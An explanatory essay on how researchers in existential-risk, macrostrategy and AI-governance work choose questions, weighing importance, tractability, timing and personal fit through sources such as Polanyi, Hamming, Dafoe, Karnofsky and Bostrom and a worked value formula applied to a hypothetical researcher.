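# Choosing What to Research in Existential Risk and AI Governance: Importance, Personal Fit and Curiosity

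## The choice researchers face

Existential-risk research is the study of risks that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Two other fields overlap with it. Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale issues matter most for humanity's long-term future and how to prioritise among them. AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. All three fields have far more open questions than researchers. Each researcher has to pick a few questions, often without learning for years whether they were good choices.

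### Who does the work

Some of the questions are far from any decision. A macrostrategy researcher might outline how an intelligence explosion would unfold, a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply as a result. Another might ask how to govern resources if civilisation expands into space. Both examples come from *Macrostrategy research*, a career review that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours and announced in May 2026. AI-governance researchers tend to work on questions closer to a law or a company policy. One might ask what an AI company should have to report after its system causes serious harm, and to whom.

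Researchers mostly produce writing and advice. Research Fellows at GovAI, an AI governance institute, write academic papers, policy memos, reports and blog posts, advise policymakers and organise events, according to GovAI's job description, *Research Fellow*.

AI macrostrategy has few employers, and they are small. 80,000 Hours names Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, as the clearest example of an organisation devoted to the field. It also lists the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Some people do this work in universities or on the "preparedness" teams of AI companies, though often alongside other duties. Two of the best-known academic centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford,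 have closed.

80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated, AI-relevant macrostrategy research. AI governance is a larger field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 500 full-time equivalents do non-technical AI safety work and about 600 do technical research. The 500 includes policy and advocacy as well as research, so it isn't directly comparable to the research figures. If macrostrategy has only dozens of researchers, one person's decision to take up a question can determine whether anyone works on it.

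Individual researchers often choose what to work on, though organisations differ in how they assign work. GovAI gives its fellows "substantial autonomy in selecting projects", and Forethought offers applicants "freedom to focus on what you think is most important" in its job advertisement *(Senior) Research Fellow*.

When judging who should have that freedom, 80,000 Hours looks for people who can reach reasonable judgements on messy, ill-defined questions, enjoy abstract and speculative work, and write well. They also need to be able to keep going largely alone, since there may be no senior colleague who has covered the same ground. The best candidates are also curious and strongly focused on making the world better. These two traits conflict when the question a person most wants to answer is different from the one whose answer would help most.

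### Weak feedback

80,000 Hours warns that macrostrategy researchers often can't check their conclusions against reality, partly because the AI systems and political dynamics they theorise about don't exist yet. Mia Taylor, who came to Forethought from empirical research, wrote after about six weeks there that the work can feel like writing documents that may or may not lead anywhere. Taylor sometimes missed the quicker feedback of empirical research.

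Weak feedback leads to wrong answers, but it also means that a badly chosen question can waste more time. In an invented example, two researchers in three-year posts each pick a question that would change nothing. The first gets a clear signal after two months and moves on, having lost about 6 per cent of the post. The second gets no signal and loses all 36 months, eighteen times as much. Without quick signals, a researcher may spend a whole career on the first question they pick.

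This is a reason to spend longer on the choice only if some people or methods pick good questions more often than chance would. If nobody can tell good questions from bad ones in advance, more deliberation wastes time.

Weak feedback also makes it hard for researchers to notice that they have chosen an unimportant question, because the feedback they do get tends to be about other things. Colleagues can say whether an argument is clear and whether they enjoyed it, but a well-made paper will be clear and enjoyable even if its question matters to nobody's decisions.

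Influence seems like a stricter test, and 80,000 Hours emphasizes it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom asked early on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and "AI welfare" is now on the agenda at Anthropic, a leading AI company. This is decent evidence that speculative work can reach people who act on it, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because 80,000 Hours chose its examples from the successes and doesn't say how many projects had no influence.

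The same review also gives an example of influential work that was wrong. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* vividly described an imminent global famine, and governments acted on the fear of overpopulation. Many Indian states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity or ration cards. The fears were greatly exaggerated, but a researcher who took government attention as proof that they had chosen a good question and answered it correctly would have felt vindicated for years.

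The problem is milder in some fields than in others. 80,000 Hours suggests trying AI governance or technical safety research before applying for macrostrategy jobs, because the topics are more concrete and the feedback is better.

### Ruth's two questions

Suppose a researcher named Ruth has a one-year fellowship and is choosing between two questions. The first is what AI companies should have to report after a serious incident, to which authority and how soon. Answering it would take months of comparing statutes and reporting forms, which she finds dull. The second is what institutions could keep one faction from seizing most of the resources if humanity settles other star systems. She thinks about this question even when she isn't working.

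A question's *importance* is how much better things would go if someone answered it well and in time. Neither dullness nor fascination is a sign of importance, so the dull question isn't necessarily the responsible choice. Suppose legislators are drafting a reporting law and would adopt a sound proposal if they had one. Ruth's answer could then determine how quickly a regulator hears about a dangerous failure, which makes her question important. But if the law will come out much the same whatever she writes, then her question, however practical it looks, is a *low-importance question*, one whose answer would change little that matters.

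The space question could also matter a great deal or very little. Early rules about who owns what might outlast any constitution on Earth, in which case very few questions matter more. But the people who eventually write those rules might know far more than Ruth and never read her work, and some argue that questions of this kind can wait. She can't resolve these uncertainties by considering which topic sounds grander.

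*Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of work on a question is likely to bring. Incident reporting looks tractable because aviation and medicine have run reporting schemes for decades, and Ruth can study what went wrong with them. For space, she can draw on treaties on Antarctica and the deep seabed and on the history of colonial land claims, but each comparison needs a long argument about whether it applies to space.

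*Neglectedness* is how little work others do on the question. Space governance is probably the most neglected option, but Ruth wouldn't be the only one working on it. MATS's *Forethought*, the page for a research-training stream in which Forethought's staff offer to mentor newcomers, lists it as a topic of interest.

*Personal fit*, unlike the considerations so far, depends on who Ruth is. It is how much a particular person would achieve on a question compared with a typical researcher who might take it up. If Ruth trained as a regulatory lawyer, she might do in a month what would take a philosopher four. If boredom then halves her working day, she loses much of that lead. She may not know which effect is larger until she has tried.

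*Curiosity* is the wish to know an answer for its own sake. A question's importance doesn't depend on whether it interests Ruth, so the questions she is curious about may not be the important ones. Her curiosity can still matter to her choice, because people work harder on what interests them.

Her curiosity might also be a clue, if the things that grip her tend to turn out well. That would take *research taste*, the ability to tell, before doing the work, which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. (80,000 Hours uses the phrase more narrowly, for noticing which questions matter.) Curiosity and taste are easy to confuse, since both feel like being drawn to a problem. A track record can distinguish them, but it is slow to build because feedback is weak.

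Finally, Ruth could choose well and then *drift*, which means moving gradually, often without noticing, from an important question to one that is easier or more interesting but matters less. Suppose she takes on incident reporting. To define an "incident", she has to work out when a system has caused a harm, and this leads her to an interesting problem in the philosophy of causation. By spring she is writing about causation, though she never decided to abandon the original question. If she took on the space question, she could drift in the same way from asking which early rules would be hard to undo to designing parliaments for colonies that nobody will found for centuries.

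### Polanyi on leaving scientists alone

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that science advances fastest when scientists choose their own problems. He held that scientists who do so still coordinate, by each adjusting to what the others have already found.

He asked readers to picture a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. They do best by working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone places a piece, the others can see what has become possible. Whoever is best positioned then takes the next step, without anyone planning the result. Dividing the pieces equally for everyone to work on at home fails because few of the pieces in any one lot fit together, and putting one person in charge of every move slows the group to that person's speed.

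Within that system, a scientist should pick a problem "neither too hard nor too easy for him", because an easy problem wastes some of his ability and an impossible one wastes all of it. Polanyi thought that problems at the right level of difficulty also excite a scientist most and best hold his attention. In his account, scientists still judge a problem's depth and importance mainly by the standards of their profession, which rewards work that is plausible, original and of scientific value. He divided scientific value into accuracy, importance for the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject.

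He rejected steering research towards public benefit, an aim he called "impossible and indeed nonsensical". His main example was a BBC radio programme in January 1945, on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. If two well-informed men couldn't foresee this application forty years after the theory, Einstein could not have foreseen it when he began.

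The example is good evidence against anyone who claims to predict the uses of basic physics. But it is a single case, chosen because an application was eventually found. Much of AI governance also deals with uses that people can already see. Ruth can name the kind of official who would read her reporting proposal, while the uses of her space question are harder to foresee, as those of relativity were in 1905.

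Polanyi also described a failed attempt at central planning. In 1945 a government grants body asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that British universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee, found its list vague and trivial, and reported that the exercise had almost no effect. He is not a neutral source, since he had objected to the exercise from the start, and one bad list doesn't show that every list is useless.

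A bigger limit for Ruth's purposes is that Polanyi was asking what advances science, and he treated practical benefits as incidental. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has a purpose outside science. Polanyi accepted that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in emergencies, and he left industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. A reader who thinks advanced AI is an emergency could therefore accept nearly everything in the essay without taking it as advice on what to study. The jigsaw analogy also depends on having many helpers who can see the same puzzle. A few dozen people working on barely connected questions may leave large parts of it unexamined.

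### Hamming's question

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave blunter advice in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He described joining the chemists' table at lunch and asking what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. He then asked why they were doing their work if it was neither important nor likely to lead to anything important, and after that he had to find other people to eat with.

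One of the chemists told Hamming months later that the remark had bothered him all summer. That chemist went on to become head of his department, and Hamming said he never heard of the others at the table again. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one table and Hamming already knew the outcome when he told the story. The chemist also said he hadn't changed his research, so if the question helped him, it did so without moving him to a new problem.

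People who repeat Hamming's question often leave out his condition that an important problem must have a reasonable line of attack, however large the consequences of solving it. He said time travel, teleportation and antigravity would bring fame and fortune to anyone who achieved them, and physicists at Bell Labs rightly didn't work on them because nobody knew how to begin. His "important" therefore combines two of the properties that Ruth needs to keep apart, importance and tractability, since in her terms a question can be hugely important even if it is hopeless.

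She already has a way to approach incident reporting. She can compare the existing schemes, find out which reports led anyone to act, and draft rules from that. She would still have to find an approach for space. Studying which early land and seabed rules proved hard to reverse might work, but just thinking hard about galactic politics would not. If she has nothing more specific after a month, Hamming's condition is a reason not to pursue the space question for now, however important the answer is.

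Hamming and Polanyi disagree about how hard individual researchers should question their choice of problem, but both judge research by its importance to science. Hamming was talking about great science of the kind that wins Nobel Prizes. To use his question, Ruth has to replace "important in your field" with something like "important for how the future goes", and her field may not reward the two equally.

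Researchers in macrostrategy ask themselves this question. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought wrote that the freedom to look for the most important questions makes this one "hard to avoid". He found that very motivating but also uncomfortable, since a researcher with that much freedom who isn't doing useful work is "out of excuses".

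## Listing questions and tracing each to a decision

Ruth has two questions, but nothing so far suggests that they are the best two open to her, so she first collects more candidate topics. She then turns each topic into a question with more than one possible answer, and for each answer she names someone who would act differently if it were true.

### From a topic to a question

Questions are easy to collect because researchers in these fields publish long lists of them. Stafforini's *The most important questions and problems* is a directory of such lists, including the economist Robin Hanson's 40 or so "big" questions and the philosopher Will MacAskill's unresolved problems in moral philosophy. 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* is more useful to a lawyer or historian who wants to know where their training would help.

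Many entries on these lists are topics rather than questions. In *GPI's research agenda*, the Global Priorities Institute stressed that it was listing broad themes and that the first step within each was to find the fruitful questions. *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list for people who give great weight to the long-term future, splits topics into questions and sub-questions. For example, the topic of how best to time work and donations includes the question of how people's "leverage over the future" will change over time, which is split into smaller questions.

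A question is probably answerable if the researcher can write down two or three possible answers and say what evidence would favour each. This is a better sign than the question's size, since some small questions can't be answered. For example, one argument for working on information security at AI companies is that companies would race each other less if they were confident that nobody could steal their secrets. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, ask whether any firm has ever taken fewer safety precautions because it feared hackers. A historian could look for such cases. Finding some would strengthen the argument, and finding none after a thorough search would weaken it.

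Lists also go out of date. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions* gives a question about suffering from controlled and uncontrolled AI a priority of 10 out of 10, but the centre warns that the page no longer reflects its priorities.

### What would be different if someone answered it

For the last step, a researcher can imagine that someone has answered the question and ask what would be different. If almost nothing would, the question has little *action-relevance*, which is the degree to which its answer would change what someone does.

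One researcher, a philosopher by training, needed this test because curiosity kept distracting them from more practical work. They had started asking how science works, mainly to resolve their own confusion. Another researcher asked which answer would be action-relevant. The philosopher realised they could spend a long time learning about science without being able to do much with the knowledge, so they changed the question to "In what ways does science not work?" Finding a particular failure would at least be a step towards fixing it. The new question is better, but it still leaves open who would do the fixing.

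Suppose a fire-prevention company commissions a study of house fires in London. The researcher could ask how scared Londoners are of fires, or whether fires are more common in homes with smokers. The company could use the second answer to decide which homes to visit. It's harder to see how the company would use the first, unless fear tracks real danger or the company wants to reassure people. So whether a question can inform a decision depends on who will use the answer.

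Even the smoking question has a weakness. If smokers' homes have far more fires, the company can act on that, but if they have about as many as everyone else's, the study may change nothing. A better study would ask whether smoking, school-age children, the age of the building or household income goes with more fires. The researcher is already collecting data on each home, so the extra questions add little work, and the study is much more likely to find something the company can use.

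Whether a null result is useful depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If it had already planned a large campaign aimed at smokers, finding no difference would be the most valuable result, because it would stop the campaign. A researcher therefore needs to know the decision-maker's default plan as well as their options. A study can be worth doing even if only an unlikely answer would be useful, provided enough depends on that answer, although a researcher who needs publications may be less willing than society should be to risk finding nothing useful.

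The test can also lead people to dismiss good questions. Early in a project, or on a foundational question, people often can't foresee how an answer will be used, as Polanyi's example of relativity shows. The philosopher accepted this and treated the test as a way to steer towards promising questions, without requiring each to have a visible application. Some researchers would go further and say that having to justify every question kills the curiosity that leads people to important ones.

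It's also easy to pass the test dishonestly. When the philosopher wrote student proposals, they were tempted to fill the relevance section with whatever would impress their supervisors, and once added qualitative methods mostly to claim a "mixed-methods approach". A fluent writer can claim that almost any project will "inform policymakers", but bluffing is harder when they have to name a specific official and decision on the form.

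### Dafoe's case for work with no immediate user

Some research may be valuable even though nobody is waiting for the answer. In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2020), who led GovAI at the time, explained why with a two-stage model. In this model, research first produces *assets*, which then help someone, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a head of state, make an important decision well. These assets include written answers, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers heard.

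Research gets credit in this model even if the decision comes many years later and concerns something the researcher didn't foresee. Dafoe's main example is international control of AI. He predicts that any plan written many years in advance will almost certainly fail, but he thinks the people who try to write one will be better prepared when the time comes.

He compares this with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of the consequences helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments tried to negotiate it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on Soviet-American bargaining, the technical details of building a bomb, and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and Bernard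 Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Nobody could have written a usable plan in 1913, but by 1946 it mattered a great deal which experts were available and whether people in power trusted them.

Dafoe contrasts this with the *product model*, in which funders pay for written answers to specific questions, much as they paid for Covid-19 vaccine research. He estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. This is a guess with no calculation behind it, and he was building a research organisation, so he had reason to favour growing the field. Dafoe also allows that written answers matter more once a problem is urgent and well defined, the extreme case being when someone is drafting a constitution for an important new institution. Governments have passed AI laws since he wrote, so by his reasoning written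 answers should now matter relatively more, at least on questions about those laws.

The model can also justify almost any question, because almost any project builds assets by teaching the researcher something and introducing them to people. If Ruth spends a year on incident reporting, she'll gain expertise and contacts there too, and she'll have an answer that somebody wants. The model is a reason to choose her space question only if working on it would give her something that incident reporting wouldn't, such as knowledge of international property law that hardly anyone in her field has.

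Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind, whose chief executive he had been advising informally. He told 80,000 Hours that working there helped him understand the decisions its leaders faced. An outsider can correctly identify who will make a decision but misjudge what that person is able to decide.

### Karnofsky's list

Holden Karnofsky was helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and thought that a lack of good research was making it hard to spend money well. Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, listed eleven questions about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He estimated that all organisations combined employed fewer than 20 people to work full-time on questions like these.

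For each question, he described the money or talent that a convincing answer could redirect. One question is how hard *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) will be. A convincing answer either way would redirect a lot of money, in nearly opposite directions. If there were good arguments that alignment will be very hard, funders could spend huge sums on persuading people of this and getting companies and countries to cooperate. If there were good arguments that it won't be, they could focus on helping the countries and companies most likely to use powerful AI wisely move faster.

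Another question is how funders who care about the long-term future should invest their money until they spend it. Together they had tens of billions of dollars, so Karnofsky estimated that one extra percentage point of return a year could easily be worth over $1 billion within ten years. This is plausible, since 1 per cent of $10 billion is $100 million a year, or $1 billion over ten years before compounding.

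A persuasive but mistaken paper on alignment could also misdirect billions of dollars. Karnofsky wanted funders to hold off on the biggest bets while good arguments against them remained, so even a strong paper might not change funding quickly. He also thought most people were unsuited to these questions, and suggested low-commitment trials that a person could stop early.

Some people in his community thought the most creative researchers should ignore lists like this and look for something nobody had thought of, such as a "Cause X" more important than any current priority, or a *crucial consideration* that overturns existing views about what matters. Karnofsky disagreed, pointing out that the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had found its big ideas very early. *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument about the enormous stakes of humanity's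 long-term future, appeared eight years before the movement had a name. Karnofsky knew of no comparable discovery in the decade before he wrote, even though the people who made the early ones were still around.

He also argued that, if transformative AI is likely this century, handling it well is probably a good way to solve whatever Cause X turned out to be, because a wiser and more powerful civilisation would be better placed to deal with it. He compared this to someone in mortal danger, who should usually escape before reconsidering their life goals. He added that work on his listed questions might turn up new crucial considerations anyway.

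The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because a decade without a discovery is strong evidence only if many capable people were searching, and Karnofsky thought very few were working on even the known questions. The argument from AI is stronger, but it depends on his view of when transformative AI will arrive and on whether the unknown problem can wait. He concedes that no one can rule out that searching for unknown considerations is the best use of someone's time.

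Karnofsky was also wary of the opposite habit, writing a tidy report on one historical case or definition in the hope that it will someday contribute to a larger answer. He thought this was reasonable, especially as practice, but he preferred to attack the big question directly because it teaches a researcher to skip details that can't change the answer, and a flawed first attempt shows others which details are worth a paper. His example was a report on the "biological anchors" method for estimating when transformative AI would arrive. The report handled many sub-questions badly, and other people then wrote reports on them.

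### What the lists contain now

The ideas that Anderljung and Carlier gathered from GovAI staff in 2021 include much of the narrower work. They wanted to help junior researchers who didn't know what to work on, and didn't claim the ideas were top priorities. Some would take a few months and others a PhD. Several of the 19 entries look for lessons from other technologies, such as the influence of American nuclear strategists in the early Cold War and the history of fears about nanotechnology. Only two have question marks in their titles. One is "Will there be a California Effect for AI?" The California Effect is the spread of strict rules from one large market to others because companies find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. The possible answers are clear enough, and a legislator who learned that their rules would spread might write them differently.

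More recent lists are longer, and some indicate who should answer each question. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, catalogue about 400 questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team. They mark which questions are too vague to be projects, which best suit people inside the US government or at AI companies, and which nobody can make progress on yet. These labels could save a newcomer months of work on a question that only an official with access to secret information can answer.

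Barnett and Scher also star the questions they consider especially important, but with their sub-questions these make up about 40 per cent of the projects, or roughly 160, so the stars don't narrow the choice very much. The stars also depend on their politics. They believe an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development is the most credible way to avoid extinction, and many of the starred questions are about how to build and enforce one. A reader who thinks a halt is impossible or unwise would star different questions.

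More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The writers drafted it from existing reports and revised it over several rounds of comments. It covers technical research and excludes policy research, but a separate note sorts the priorities into areas that policymakers recognise, including cyber misuse, child safety and AI agents. On child safety, Bengio and colleagues judge that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. Someone who wants to protect children might therefore do more good by getting companies to adopt existing tools than by inventing another detector. Because so many people had to agree on the list, it probably leaves out some important questions that divide experts.

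Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for its institute, which plans to use internal company information to study AI's effects on the economy, security and society. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) comes with $200 million for outside researchers who study how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. The funding makes this second agenda a good guide to what research Anthropic will pay for, but Anthropic is also choosing which questions people study about an industry it helps to lead.

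Forethought has published pieces whose titles are questions, such as *Should There Be an International AGI Project?* and *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* Governments could probably use an answer to the first, since they would have to decide whether to join such a project. To trace the second to a decision, a researcher would have to work out whose plans depend on which type comes first.

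### Ruth traces her two questions

Suppose Ruth starts with the broad topic of AI incidents. She has some reason to think it matters, because Bengio and colleagues name shared incident reporting as a priority across all their policy areas. She still needs a question, so she decides to ask how soon after a serious incident a company should have to file its first report. The rest of this example is invented.

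A lawyer drafting a reporting bill for a legislative committee would use Ruth's answer. The current draft gives companies 15 days to report an incident. If Ruth found that early warnings in other industries had prevented further harm, the lawyer would require a short notice within 24 hours and leave the full report for later. If early notices were mostly wrong and overwhelmed the regulator, the lawyer would keep the 15-day deadline and use Ruth's evidence to oppose an amendment shortening it. If the deadline hardly mattered because employees were hiding incidents for fear of punishment, the lawyer would leave it unchanged and add protection for people who report.

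The committee will settle the text on 1 March, and the lawyer wants any new evidence by 1 February. If Ruth starts in October, she has four months, which is enough to compare perhaps three schemes but not ten. Finding a deadline can itself take research. For example, Barnard and Robertson list as an open question whether AI safety organisations should have documents ready by particular dates for the European Union's standard-setting process.

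Before doing any of this, Ruth should phone the lawyer. She may learn that the parties have already agreed on 15 days and are arguing only about which agency receives the reports. If so, she can change her question after a week's work instead of four months'.

Ruth makes good progress on the space question at first. She can list several ways to stop one faction from seizing most of the resources, such as dividing the claims in advance or setting up a common authority. She can also draw on a piece Forethought published in September 2026 about using superintelligent surveillance to prevent "galactic anarchy".

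She can't name anyone who would act differently depending on what she finds. The people who will write those rules may not have been born yet, and no official today faces a choice that depends on her answer. The question could still be very important, but she can't show that by pointing to a decision.

Ruth could look for an earlier decision that affects the later one. For example, a government might soon have to take a position on who owns material mined from asteroids, and its lawyers would want to know whether that position would be hard to reverse once companies had invested in reliance on it. The lawyers would use the answer, and they may need it by a particular date. But this question is much narrower than the one Ruth likes thinking about, and she would have to check that asteroid rules are likely to shape what happens between the stars.

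## Estimating what an answer is worth and when it is needed

Ruth knows who would use an answer about reporting deadlines and when the lawyer needs it. She doesn't yet know whether the answer is worth four months of her fellowship. She can make a rough estimate by multiplying four numbers:

V = p × q × G × f

V is the value of working on the question, p is the chance that she reaches a usable answer, and q is the chance that a usable answer changes a decision. G is the gain if the decision changes, and f is the share of that gain that people would lose if they had to wait for someone else to find the answer.

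### Two questions about the same bill

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ruth sets p at 0.3 because other industries' records may be too incomplete to show whether early warnings prevented further harm.

To estimate q, she goes back to the answers she might find. If she gets a usable answer, she thinks there's a 60 per cent chance that it supports the 15-day deadline already in the draft. That would change nothing, assuming the amendment to shorten the deadline would fail anyway. There's a 30 per cent chance that it supports notice within 24 hours, and a 10 per cent chance that it shows the real problem is employees hiding incidents. She guesses that the lawyer would have a one in four chance of getting either change through the committee. So q is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.1.

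Ruth sets G at 1,000 units. The unit is arbitrary, as long as she uses the same one for every question. She sets f at 0.5 because she thinks there's an even chance that someone else would give the lawyer the same answer in time. Her work adds the whole gain if nobody else would, and nothing otherwise.

0.3 × 0.1 × 1000 × 0.5 = 15

Ruth could instead compare how existing AI laws define an "incident". The laws are public, so p is 0.8. But the drafters are happy with their definition, so q is only 0.01, and law firms often publish such comparisons, so f is 0.1. If a better definition would help as much as a better deadline, G is still 1,000.

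0.8 × 0.01 × 1000 × 0.1 = 0.8

The deadline question is worth about 19 times as much, even though Ruth is less than half as likely to answer it. If she had chosen only by her chance of success, she would have picked the less valuable definitions question. The gap narrows once she counts her time. The deadline question would take four months and yield 3.75 units a month, while the definitions question would take one month and yield 0.8. The definitions question would be the better use of her time only if she could finish it in under a week.

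The formula includes importance, tractability and neglectedness, but they don't each correspond to a single letter. Importance is roughly q × G. Tractability is how quickly p rises as Ruth puts in more work. Neglectedness tends to raise f, because a question that few people are studying is less likely to be answered soon. But f is close to zero for the question of how to govern other star systems, even if nobody is studying it, because others have a century in which to start. A dozen people may be studying reporting deadlines, and f is still high because all of them will publish after the vote.

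Some gains build up over time instead of depending on a single vote. If a reporting rule would bring the same benefit every year for 20 years, and legislators would adopt it two years later without Ruth, she gets credit for two of the 20 years, so f is 2/20, or 0.1.

Ruth has to estimate q on the assumption that she already has a usable answer. Otherwise she could easily count the same doubt twice, by lowering q because she might not find an answer when p already accounts for that.

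The formula also leaves out the harm that a wrong answer could do. Suppose Ruth has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a persuasive wrong answer, the committee would act on that answer one time in ten, and acting on it would do 500 units of harm. She should subtract 0.1 × 0.1 × 500, or 5 units, from the question's value, which reduces it by a third. V also leaves out benefits, namely the expertise and contacts that Dafoe thought made up most of the value of AI governance research.

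The method is unreliable for a question like Ruth's about space. She might put G at a billion units, because the rules could affect whole galaxies, with p at 0.05 and f at 0.01. If q is one in 10,000, the question is worth 50 units, more than three times as much as the deadline question. If q is one in a million, it's worth half a unit. Ruth has no evidence about which value of q is closer to the truth, so the result depends almost entirely on the number she knows least about.

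### Bostrom on arriving earlier

Chapter 15 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities, addresses f in this formula. Bostrom argued that a discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would be, so its value is the value of having the information sooner. That value may be tiny even if the information is very valuable. The mathematician Olle Häggström quoted the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) and largely defended it, although he expected it to anger his colleagues.

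Getting an answer sooner helps most when someone uses it immediately. If the answer serves only as a foundation for more theory, Bostrom argued, speed matters only if that theory is both important and urgent.

Bostrom applied this to the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. If others would soon have solved a medallist's problem, the world probably gained little from the medallist solving it first. He compared that gain with what such a talented person could have achieved elsewhere. He suggested that some medallists may have spent their lives on the wrong problem, perhaps one that attracted them mainly because it was famously hard.

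Some philosophical questions, such as what reality fundamentally is, may be worth answering for their own sake. Bostrom thought many of them could wait, because superintelligent AI or people with enhanced minds would answer them better than today's philosophers can. In his view, someone who cares about the answers should therefore help make sure that such successors exist.

An invented case shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that knowing the answer to some deep question is worth one unit a year for the next million years. A philosopher who solves it 30 years early adds 30 units, so f is only 0.00003. Raising the chance that humanity survives to learn the answer by one in 10,000 would instead add about 100 units. This result depends heavily on how long the benefits last. If they lasted only 100,000 years, the same work on survival would add about 10 units, and the philosopher would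 do more good by working on the question.

The comparison also assumes that this philosopher could do useful work on survival. Great mathematicians may be mediocre at AI safety, and some would hate it.

Bostrom added in a footnote that he didn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy. He thought it "probably very good" that some people can follow their curiosity without considering usefulness. He was suggesting that, at the margin, some of the best minds might want to move to theoretical problems where it matters whether the solution comes a little sooner, once they realise that machines may soon outdo them.

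The best objection Häggström could find to the argument was that the value of mathematics might lie in the work of discovery, and might depend on ordinary humans doing that work. He had some sympathy with this as a chess player, since he enjoyed studying grandmasters' games far more than those of stronger computer programs. But he thought it was a poor reason for taxpayers to fund mathematics, because hardly anyone except mathematicians can enjoy a difficult proof.

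The work of discovery may matter more in AI governance, where Dafoe expected it to prepare the advisers whom officials will later need.

One of Häggström's readers objected that nobody can tell when a result will be needed. Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then roughly a century old. The reader pointed out that discovering the theorem 50 years later would have done no harm but 200 years later would have mattered, and that nobody could have known this when the theorem was new. Häggström agreed that such judgements are terribly hard but said researchers can't avoid making them. Someone with no view about which problems are pressing would have no reason to prefer the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, to finding out whether some arbitrary interval contains an odd or even number of primes.

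Ruth's deadline question is an easier case than the theorem, because the date is on the committee's calendar.

### Two proofs on the same day

Häggström's own objection concerns credit. His friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced their proof of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known open problem, on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different one.

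Häggström made three simplifying assumptions: that the teams worked independently, which was almost true; that having two proofs is no better than having one, which he called plainly false; and that without either team, the proof would have taken another ten years, which was pure speculation.

On these assumptions, Linusson and Wästlund's paper had no value by Bostrom's measure, because the world would have had a proof that day without it. The same is true of the other team's paper, yet the two papers together brought the proof forward by ten years.

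It isn't unusual for two things to be worth more together than apart. Häggström gave the example of a hot dog and a bun, since he might not want either without the other. But a hot dog is only part of the meal, whereas each paper contained everything people wanted, a proof ten years early. He found the case of the papers strange and left it unresolved.

The puzzle is less troubling for someone still choosing what to work on. Suppose that, before starting, each team gives the other a 50 per cent chance of finishing that year, and expects a ten-year wait if both fail. A team that succeeds then brings the proof forward by five years on average, so the work was a reasonable bet even though it turned out to make no difference.

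It remains a problem for anyone who assigns credit afterwards, such as a funder reviewing old grants. One solution is the *Shapley value*, which averages what each contributor adds across every order in which they could have joined. Whichever team joins first adds ten years and the other adds nothing, so each gets credit for five. This is fairer, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's question, since the world would have been no worse off if only one of the teams had been missing.

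The two measures can also lead to different choices. If each team had been certain that the other would succeed, both could have stopped, reasoning that their own work added nothing, and nobody would have had a proof for ten years.

### Leaving questions to later AI systems

If AI systems will soon do good research, Bostrom's argument applies to questions that Ruth might take up this year. The post *Which questions can't we punt* argues for leaving many AI strategy questions to those systems and working now on decisions that can't wait. Its priority questions are mostly about the early part of the transition to advanced AI. They include whether that period will bring acute risks, such as coups, and how checks and balances should adapt. Others are which early choices will be hard to reverse and which kinds of work people might want to automate sooner, such as helping a society make sense of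 events.

By this standard, Ruth's question about asteroid mining looks better than her question about other star systems. A government may have to take a position on asteroid mining before AI systems can give it good advice, but nobody has to decide by then how other star systems should be governed.

AI systems may later do so much work on a question that today's work on it becomes unnecessary. If the chance of this is r, a commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* reasoned, today's work keeps only 1 − r of its value. It loses half its value if r is 50 per cent and nine-tenths if r is 90 per cent. The commenter thought few questions would reach 90 per cent, and concluded that people should consider this discount when choosing a question but shouldn't rule any question out because of it.

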